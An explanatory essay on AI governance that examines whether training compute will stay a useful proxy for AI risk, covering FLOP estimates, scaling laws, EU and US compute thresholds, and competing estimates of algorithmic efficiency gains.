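# Will the link between training compute and AI risk weaken gradually or break suddenly?

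## What is training compute, and why is it treated as a sign of risk?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training the largest language models now takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

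Training compute serves as an easily measured proxy for the danger a model poses, which is hard to measure directly. The operations themselves are harmless, but models trained with more compute tend to pose more risk. Every rule that uses compute as a sign of risk depends on this statistical relation, the compute-risk link, so it matters how long the link will hold and whether it will weaken over years or break suddenly. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended such rules and expected any weakening to be gradual.

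### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, the computer feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of one), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. That gives a rule of thumb:

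C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses this formula as the standard approximation. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only the active parameters in N.

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in July 2024, for anyone to estimate its training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical report, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Multiplying 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports.

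Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the same total. Chip makers quote speed in operations per second (FLOP/s), while training compute is the total number of operations performed by the end of the run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. In Heim and Koessler's example, one NVIDIA A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Some writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that even official documents confuse the two.

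Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that covers the whole model family, reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, or 1.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Each chip performed about 400 trillion FLOP/s, so the hardware count comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17 percent more than the count from parameters and tokens. Lost time probably explains much of the gap, since Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reported that useful training took up a little over 90 percent of elapsed time.

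This calculation has to use the speed the chips actually achieved. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the number format Meta used, and Meta reached only 38 to 43 percent of that. Using the peak would give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times too much. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) describe a hardware-based and an architecture-based method, and according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, they allow an error of 30 percent. The two Llama counts agree within that margin.

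### What the total includes and leaves out

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training is the long first run on general data, in which the model learns to predict text and acquires most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model for use, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions or improving its coding and reasoning.

There is disagreement about whether to count post-training as part of training compute. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because in 2024 fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The EU's AI Act includes it, along with the compute developers use to generate synthetic training data. Yet Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Researchers call this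 equivalent increase a compute-equivalent gain.

Inference compute, which the 6ND rule leaves out, is the computation a trained model uses when it answers or acts. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can, over time, use several orders of magnitude more than training did.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. It rises as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, so a newer model can match an older one with less compute. A fixed number of FLOP therefore corresponds to more capability each year.

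### From compute to prediction error

Training compute is treated as a sign of risk because more compute lowers a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Heim and Koessler make this argument but grant that none of these links is exact, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The imprecision builds up quickly. In a hypothetical case where each of the three correlations was 0.8 and the errors at each step were independent, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5.

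The connection between compute and prediction error has the best evidence. Researchers call the error "loss", and a scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this curve to the results:

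L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because human language is not fully predictable. The term A / N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B / D^β is the penalty for training on limited data. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit. Since C ≈ 6ND, more compute allows more parameters, more tokens or both, which shrinks the penalties. The returns diminish, however. If α were 0.3, a round number for illustration, a model would need about ten times the parameters to halve the size penalty.

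The formula also shows that models trained with equal compute can have different losses, depending on how the developer divides the budget between parameters and training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The earlier Gopher used the same compute budget, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.5 percent, over seven points more than Gopher.

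Their result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which developers now often ignore on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and a company that expects heavy use would prefer a small model that is cheap to run. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter, using 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the formula, a larger model could have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

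The formula also doesn't extrapolate well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula, fitted to smaller runs, predicts the loss of larger ones, and found that its shortcomings grew with the gap in compute. These findings don't cast doubt on whether more compute lowers loss, but they do mean that a compute total determines a model's loss only roughly. What the model can do is a further question.

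### From prediction error to capability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a low loss is weak evidence of any single skill. Before training its largest Llama model, Meta tried to predict specific skills from compute. Its researchers used runs of up to 10^22 FLOP to estimate how the loss on the correct answers to a test falls as compute increases. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to the share of questions a model gets right, adding data from the older Llama 2 models. For ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast for the 405B model was only slightly too low. That is good evidence that compute can predict capability across a gap of more than three orders of magnitude, though it comes from one developer, working with closely related models on a multiple-choice test.

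Other skills have improved less steadily. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until further scaling reversed the trend. On others, performance seemed to jump. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but scores rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 at about that much training compute and the next smaller version at roughly half.

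Critics reply that all-or-nothing scoring produces these jumps. A model may get steadily closer to the right sum but keep failing the test until the whole answer is correct. The critics may well be right, but their explanation should reassure a regulator only to a limited extent. The complete result is often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and a smooth measure of progress helps only if someone has identified the right one in advance.

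### From capability to risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Capability adds to risk because many skills can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. People also rely more heavily on capable models, which makes failures more harmful. But a more accurate and robust model fails less often. Heim and Koessler say they had no data on which of these last two effects is larger.

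Much of the risk comes from outside the model. It depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, what safeguards surround it, and how well hospitals, banks or power companies can withstand an attack. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic recently gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Releasing it to everyone would presumably have made the risk much greater without changing its training compute. Training compute also stays fixed once training ends, while attackers keep learning and defenders keep repairing their software.

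### Why regulators chose compute all the same

Koessler and colleagues compare three measures a rule could use. Risk estimates would be ideal but are still unreliable. Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does and are easier to carry out than risk estimates, but they can only be run once there is a model to test. Training compute is the crudest of the three measures and by far the easiest to determine.

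A developer can also calculate training compute before training begins, once it has chosen the model's size and training data. It has strong financial reasons to do so. Precautions such as protecting the model's parameters against theft can then be in place from the first day of training.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many a customer used and for how long, without access to the model's design or data. A compute limit is also hard to game, because a developer using the same methods gets a less capable model if it uses less compute. If the limit were on a benchmark score instead, the developer might tune the model to score below it with little loss of real capability.

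Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, in 2024 prices and assuming a rental rate of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call optimistic. At that rate, Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours would cost about $56 million, twice what their estimate implies for a model of its size. The dollar figures are therefore rough, and they fall as chips improve, but the argument depends on cost rising in proportion to compute, not on the exact amounts.

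The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk. The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. It required developers to notify the government and share test results. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds. Both are aimed at frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, and both work as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the EU threshold may argue from its model's actual capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models itself. Missing a dangerous model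 is a more serious error than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous model may reach the public before any regulator has examined it, while the harmless one only requires some testing and paperwork from its developer.

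## What would count as slow drift, and what as a sudden break?

Much of the dispute over how long the compute-risk link will last concerns the step from compute to capability, and a simple formula shows how that step can change:

capability = a(t) + b(t) × log10(C) + scatter

Capability is a broad score that combines many tests. C is training compute in units of 10^25 FLOP, so log10(C) is 0 for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and 1 for a model trained with 10^26. The level, a, is therefore the average score at time t of models trained with 10^25 FLOP. The slope, b, is how many points each tenfold increase in compute adds. Scatter is how much better or worse a particular model does than expected from its compute, for example because its developer had cleaner data.

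Suppose, for illustration, that the level is 100, the slope is 10 and the scatter has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, a 10^25 model then scores 100, a 10^26 model 110 and a 10^27 model 120. The real relation need not be a straight line, and risk also depends on attackers, defenders and safeguards, but the formula is good enough to distinguish changes that people often treat as the same.

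### Level, slope and scatter

Gains in algorithmic efficiency raise the level. If it rises from 100 to 110, a 10^25 model can do what used to take 10^26. In general, a rise of Δ points has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(Δ/b), a factor called the improvement's compute-equivalent gain. Those ten points can come from years of small refinements or from a single new training method. Either way, if every developer adopts the improvement, every model gains the same amount and their order stays the same.

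A fall in the slope means that extra compute adds less capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this happens near a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer who uses ten times as much compute on that task gains almost nothing, and small developers catch up with large ones. They suggest that language models may never reach such a ceiling, because people keep producing new text to train on. The slope would normally fall slowly, as a field approached its ceiling, but it could fall suddenly if a new method made capability depend mainly on something other than compute, such as rare data. The slope can also rise. Heim and Koessler note that some post-training techniques work better on larger models, which widens the gap between large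 and small models.

As scatter grows, compute becomes a worse predictor of capability. With the invented numbers, and if the deviations follow a bell curve, a 10^25 model outscores a 10^26 model in about 1 of every 100 pairs. If the scatter grows from 3 points to 15, that happens in about 32 of every 100. Cutting the slope from 10 to 2 and leaving the scatter at 3 also gives 32, because the chance of such a reversal depends only on the ratio of slope to scatter. The two changes create different problems for a regulator, though. With a shallow slope, all models are about equally capable, and a threshold mostly burdens whoever uses the most compute. With large scatter, some models trained with little compute are far more capable than their compute suggests, and the threshold misses them.

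Two OpenAI models suggest how wide the scatter can be, although the published comparison uses pre-training loss instead of compute. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good results. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 scored 149. A ranking by loss would have put them in the wrong order. A ranking by compute might have put them in the right order if OpenAI spent enough on o3's reinforcement learning, which counts toward training compute.

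Secrecy can also turn a general rise in capability at a given amount of compute into scatter between companies' models. Pilz and colleagues first assume that all developers benefit equally from better methods, then drop the assumption because leading companies increasingly keep their advances to themselves. If one company finds a tenfold improvement in efficiency and keeps it secret, its models trained with 10^25 FLOP match its rivals' models trained with 10^26. Ranking the companies by compute then gives the wrong order until the method spreads. An outsider comparing models would see the scatter grow first and the general level of capability rise only later.

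### An outdated threshold or a weakened link

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute score 110, the score at which a dangerous capability appears. Better methods then raise scores by ten points at any given amount of compute, so a 10^25 model now scores 110 but falls below the threshold. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for requiring official approval of advanced AI models, warns of this problem. The threshold is out of date, but the link between compute and capability has not weakened. A 10^26 model now scores 120 and a 10^27 model 130, so compute ranks that year's models as well as before.

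Pilz and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern. In their model, more efficient training has an access effect, which lets developers reach a given performance for less money, and a performance effect, which gives them more performance for the same money. They imagine a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, who all benefit from the same improvements. The large investor is the first to reach a dangerous capability, and by the time the smaller company reaches it, the large investor has reached a more dangerous one. The biggest spenders therefore remain the best place to look for new dangers, even as older ones spread. The argument holds only if the formula's slope stays well above zero and its scatter stays small.

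A regulator can correct an outdated threshold by changing the number. But if the slope has vanished, or the scatter is large enough to hide it, models on either side of any threshold would be about equally likely to be dangerous, and the regulator would need a different measure.

Heim and Koessler use similar language for a threshold becoming outdated and for the link between compute and risk weakening. They write that efficiency gains may weaken the relation between a specific threshold and the corresponding level of risk, which describes an outdated threshold. They also consider whether AI research might move away from deep learning, the approach behind current models, or whether pre-training might come to matter less for a model's final capabilities. Either change would damage the link itself. They "do not anticipate an abrupt disruption" to this link, but someone could accept that forecast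 and still expect any fixed threshold to go out of date quickly. They were partly answering Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and also warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete, which could be true even if compute does track risk.

Lowering a compute threshold keeps up with a dangerous capability as it takes less compute to reach, but also brings in smaller developers. Leaving the threshold alone brings in more developers too, since, as *Certified Safe* notes, the price of compute keeps falling and more firms can afford a run above the line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. It forecasts no clear upward trend for thresholds that move with the largest model. Those set 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude below it would capture about 7, 15 or 21 to 22 models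 a year, with wide uncertainty.

A moving threshold keeps the workload steady, but models with older dangerous capabilities can eventually fall below it. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP, the largest model has just reached that amount, and the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest model's compute. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. If the largest model keeps that pace, the threshold also rises fourfold a year. If the compute needed for the capability falls threefold a year, the gap between the two shrinks by a factor of 12 a year and closes after about 11 months. From then on, a developer could build a model with the capability and stay below the threshold, even if ranking that year's models by compute also ranked them perfectly by risk.

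### How fast is abrupt?

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor g every year. After t years it is

10^26 / g^t

and it takes 1 / log10(g) years to fall tenfold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. The table shows how much depends on where in that range the true value lies.

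| Yearly factor g | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Fall in two months | Fall in one year | Fall in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.2-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.5-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 60 | under 7 months | 2-fold | 60-fold | 3,600-fold |

These figures also show how long a safety margin lasts. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set a threshold about an order of magnitude lower than they otherwise would, to allow for later post-training improvements. If all progress counted against that margin, it would last 2.1 years at the table's slowest rate (g = 3) and under 7 months at the fastest. A single tenfold improvement would use it up at once.

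Whether such an improvement counts as abrupt depends on how long it takes to revise a rule. Heim and Koessler recommend that officials examine the threshold at least every couple of months. At g = 3, the requirement falls only 1.2-fold in two months, so a sudden tenfold drop, more than twelve times the expected change in orders of magnitude, is clearly a break. If a revision takes two years, the authority should already expect a ninefold fall, and the same improvement roughly doubles the expected change in orders of magnitude. At g = 60, two years of ordinary progress lower the requirement 3,600-fold, and another factor of ten hardly matters.

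By this standard, an authority that rarely revises its rules will see few breaks, because so much drift builds up between revisions. Its threshold will still be out of date most of the time. A forecast of gradual change is reassuring only if the authority can act before ordinary progress uses up its margin.

The yearly factor is also an average, which can hide sudden steps. Pilz and colleagues point out that progress in image recognition came unevenly, from separate innovations such as batch normalization and residual connections (two changes to how the networks process data). A g of 3 could mean a 10 percent improvement every month, or no progress for 2.1 years and then a tenfold improvement overnight. A regulator would have plenty of warning with the monthly improvements but none with the overnight one.

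No natural boundary separates slow drift from a sudden break. Barnett describes a spectrum from business-as-usual progress to a new paradigm, meaning a far more efficient way of building AI. He places inference scaling, in which a developer gets better results by letting a trained model run for longer, somewhere on that spectrum.

Drift can also speed up without any jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the group's capability index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. The best score also reflects larger training runs, so it does not measure g directly. But if g rose from 3 to 10 without a regulator noticing, the requirement would fall 100-fold in two years instead of the expected 9-fold. A regulator who reviewed it then would find a gap of about a factor of 11, about as large as the gap a sudden tenfold improvement leaves.

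These figures all concern capability, and risk may change at a different rate. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold must fall, because society may get better at coping with models of a given capability. This seems too optimistic as a general rule. If attackers become more numerous or determined, which Heim and Koessler consider possible, a threshold meant to track risk would have to fall faster than g.

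Even steady progress would eventually make any compute threshold ineffective. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. For a rough sense of scale, one A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year at its top speed. A training requirement of 10^26 FLOP would fall to that level in 8.4 years at g = 3, four years at g = 10 and a little over two years at g = 60. No one knows whether any of these rates could continue for that long.

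### Events that can look like a break

A smooth decline can cross a legal threshold on a particular day. At g = 3, the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by about 0.3 percent a day. Once it falls below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer can reach the capability without triggering the rule, even though the technology has barely changed since the day before. The crossing may look even more sudden in practice, because nobody observes the compute requirement directly. Regulators would see only a new model that reached the capability with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, when earlier models had needed more than 10^25. To tell whether this was a break, they would have to compare it with earlier models of similar ability and check whether the compute needed had been falling at the same rate all along.

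News about an old change can have a similar effect. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

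In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the statement bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and asked whether clusters too small to be monitored might already be dangerous. Another commenter replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the largest ones could still have used more than 10^26. Either way, the models were already in use, and nothing about them changed on 4 December. Outsiders learned that their estimates of the level, a, had been too low. They could not tell from the announcement alone whether a had risen slowly or in one step, because that would require a compute figure and a date for each model.

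Harm can also jump while capability rises smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each step 80 percent of the time. The whole attack then works about 11 percent of the time. If the model's success rate at each step rises to 95 percent, the attack works about 60 percent of the time, more than five times as often. An attacker who had found the model useless might suddenly find it worth using.

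In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the loss of successive models on a fixed set of text as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent ones. Below 0.8, he writes, "transformative capabilities" appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics, and nobody could have known in advance that they would appear there. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76 brought a rush of important results. It also mentions a footnote in which OpenAI says that its loss curve accelerated steeply in 2026, so the underlying progress was not perfectly steady either.

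In a case like this, compute may still rank the models correctly by risk. If the models trained with the most compute are the first to become dangerous, as Pilz and colleagues expect, the link between compute and risk has become steeper at that point, not weaker. The danger to the public is just as real, but the remedy is different, because a compute threshold can still pick out the right models to examine if it is low enough to catch them before the jump in harm. It is much harder to know where that jump will come, and Pachocki expects further abilities to appear that OpenAI cannot yet name and may not be testing for.

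## Why do many expect the link to weaken slowly?

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that training compute may become a less precise proxy for risk and might one day stop being an effective proxy at all. But they "do not anticipate an abrupt disruption" in this relationship. They thought any shift would probably come gradually, over an extended period. They did not say how long that period might be or how large a change would count as abrupt.

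They make this forecast in two sentences and cite nothing in support. In their executive summary, they write more cautiously that the shift "might occur gradually rather than abruptly", and they attribute it to rising algorithmic efficiency. In the main text, they attribute it instead to a move away from deep learning or a decline in the importance of pre-training. Efficiency could easily rise gradually, but it is harder to see why a new way of building AI would have to arrive slowly.

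They come closest to giving a reason in a later passage on post-training. They expect post-training methods to keep improving in small steps, but not to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of scaling and match a model with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute.

Their paper and related research supply four premises for a fuller argument. Scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude, efficiency comes from many small improvements, new methods take time to mature and spread, and the biggest spenders use the improvements too. If all four premises are true, capability at a given amount of compute rises slowly, while compute remains about as useful for ranking models as before.

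### How far the scaling laws reach

A lot of evidence supports the premise about scaling laws. Pilz and colleagues list studies that found such laws in language, acoustic modelling, protein structure prediction and recommender systems. The range of compute is also wide. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that training compute for language models grew by seven orders of magnitude in about ten years.

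A good test of whether capability kept pace comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, because they measured capability without using any information about compute. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), into a single scale. To do this they assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the difficulty of the benchmark:

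score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues then plotted capability against training compute and found that each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same amount of capability.

This is good evidence that the slope of the relation has stayed positive, but it is much less useful to a regulator for judging the level. A scaling law describes what a developer gains by using more compute with one method, but it doesn't predict how much better the next method will be. Even the advice that developers draw from such laws can change quickly. In 2020 Kaplan and others recommended putting relatively little of any extra compute into more data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues showed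 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. More compute had lowered the loss all along, but developers who had followed the old advice could now reach a lower loss with the same compute.

Heim and Koessler know that the laws are only observations from past data. They call the prediction that the pattern will continue the "scaling hypothesis", and they accept that it could fail.

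### Why the largest runs tend to stay ahead

The previous section introduced Pilz and colleagues' argument that large developers stay ahead even as better methods make a given capability cheaper. In their model, a developer's money buys operations, and the operations buy performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(money))

The function f_h depends on hardware prices, and f_a depends on algorithmic efficiency. An improvement in either one makes a given capability cheaper (the access effect) and lets a given budget buy more performance (the performance effect).

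Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^25 FLOP at $7 million. In the previous section's invented scores, a model trained with that much compute scores 100, and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. If hardware doubles its operations per dollar every two years, about the historical pace, and better methods cut the compute needed for any score threefold a year, the cost of a given score falls about 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold in 19 months.

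| Training budget | Score today | After 19 months | After 38 months | After 57 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| $7 million | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| $700,000 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |

Each row shows the performance effect, since the same money buys ten more points every 19 months. The access effect appears in the price of a score of 120, which falls from $700 million today to $700,000 at the end. If a dangerous capability appears at 120, the largest developer reaches it first and the smallest more than three years later. By then the largest developer is at 140, where it may find new dangers that nobody else has met. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use those years to prepare, which requires the leading developers to report what they find.

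Actual training prices have fallen in much this way. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on GPT-3, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Meanwhile, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4, which by outside estimates had used more training compute than any other model at the time. GPT-4 showed new skills in mathematics and coding.

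The table holds budgets constant, but leading developers have raised theirs. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about 22 times as much as GPT-3. On the invented scale, that increase would add another 13 points. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Smaller developers can rarely keep up, so the gap may widen even as everyone's methods improve.

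Like the performance ceilings described earlier, specialised models are an exception, because they can be dangerous with little compute. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and needed only about 10^20 FLOP, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3. They think similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. The argument that the largest runs lead therefore applies only to general-purpose models, and a compute threshold set for those models would not cover a small biological tool.

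Small developers can also get a capability without paying to train it, if a large company publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them. The capability then spreads in a day instead of three years. This is bad for safety, but it doesn't weaken the link between compute and risk, because the model still took a large training run and a compute threshold would have covered it from the start.

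### How quickly new methods spread

The expectation of slow change also depends on how quickly developers adopt new methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think advances now spread mainly when employees change companies, and that leaks and independent discovery account for some of the rest.

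When a discovery spreads slowly, most of the field can't jump ahead at once, but the company that made it can use it immediately. If that company is one of the biggest spenders, ranking models by training compute still works. If it is a small company, its model could lead the field with modest compute until others copy the method. Pilz and colleagues give a reason to expect discoveries to come more often from large companies, which can pay for large research teams and attract the best people. A small company could still make the discovery first, and the argument assumes that people, not AI systems, do the research.

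### How fast efficiency has risen

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and others, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They modified the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token counted for a little more every year, then fitted the size of that yearly gain to past results. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period.

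Their calculation treats all developers as equally good at any given date, which is plainly untrue. Parker Whitfill argued that the real rate might be as much as nine times slower, a critique that Anson Ho himself has since called potentially devastating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its figure of 2- to 6-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues tried again in December 2025, this time with their new capability scale instead of loss. They needed the slope and the yearly rise in the level, the same two quantities as in the previous section's formula. For the slope, they looked at models that one developer had trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute, so that better methods could not distort the comparison. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. On average, tenfold more compute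 added about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models, the level rose by about 0.30 points a year. The yearly compute-equivalent gain is then

10^(0.30 / 0.39) ≈ 6

The range around this estimate runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. The first two Llama families imply yearly gains of 5 and 4. In the Llama 3.1 family, extra compute added less capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress, and the estimate rises to 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but found no good reason to throw it out.

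Later that month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, published a much higher range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post combines Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with a general capability score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines, but the weights were the researcher's own judgement. The researcher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

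Ho reviewed the published estimates again in 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Including their error bars, the estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, including post-training, was about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold |
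|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, distilled ones excluded | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 60-fold | under 7 months |

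### Why the estimates differ

The MIRI figures are high partly because they measure catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reproduce a capability that someone else has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out because a compute total for the small model alone omits the compute used to train the larger one.

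Both kinds of figure are useful to a regulator. The catch-up rate shows how soon developers will be able to reproduce a known danger with less training compute than a fixed threshold. It does not show that small developers will discover new dangers first, because distillation requires a stronger model that someone has already trained.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the capability level researchers choose as a target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this with image recognition, where an earlier study had found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known classifier. If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with a little more compute, so newer methods look only slightly better. Old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to the newer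 methods.

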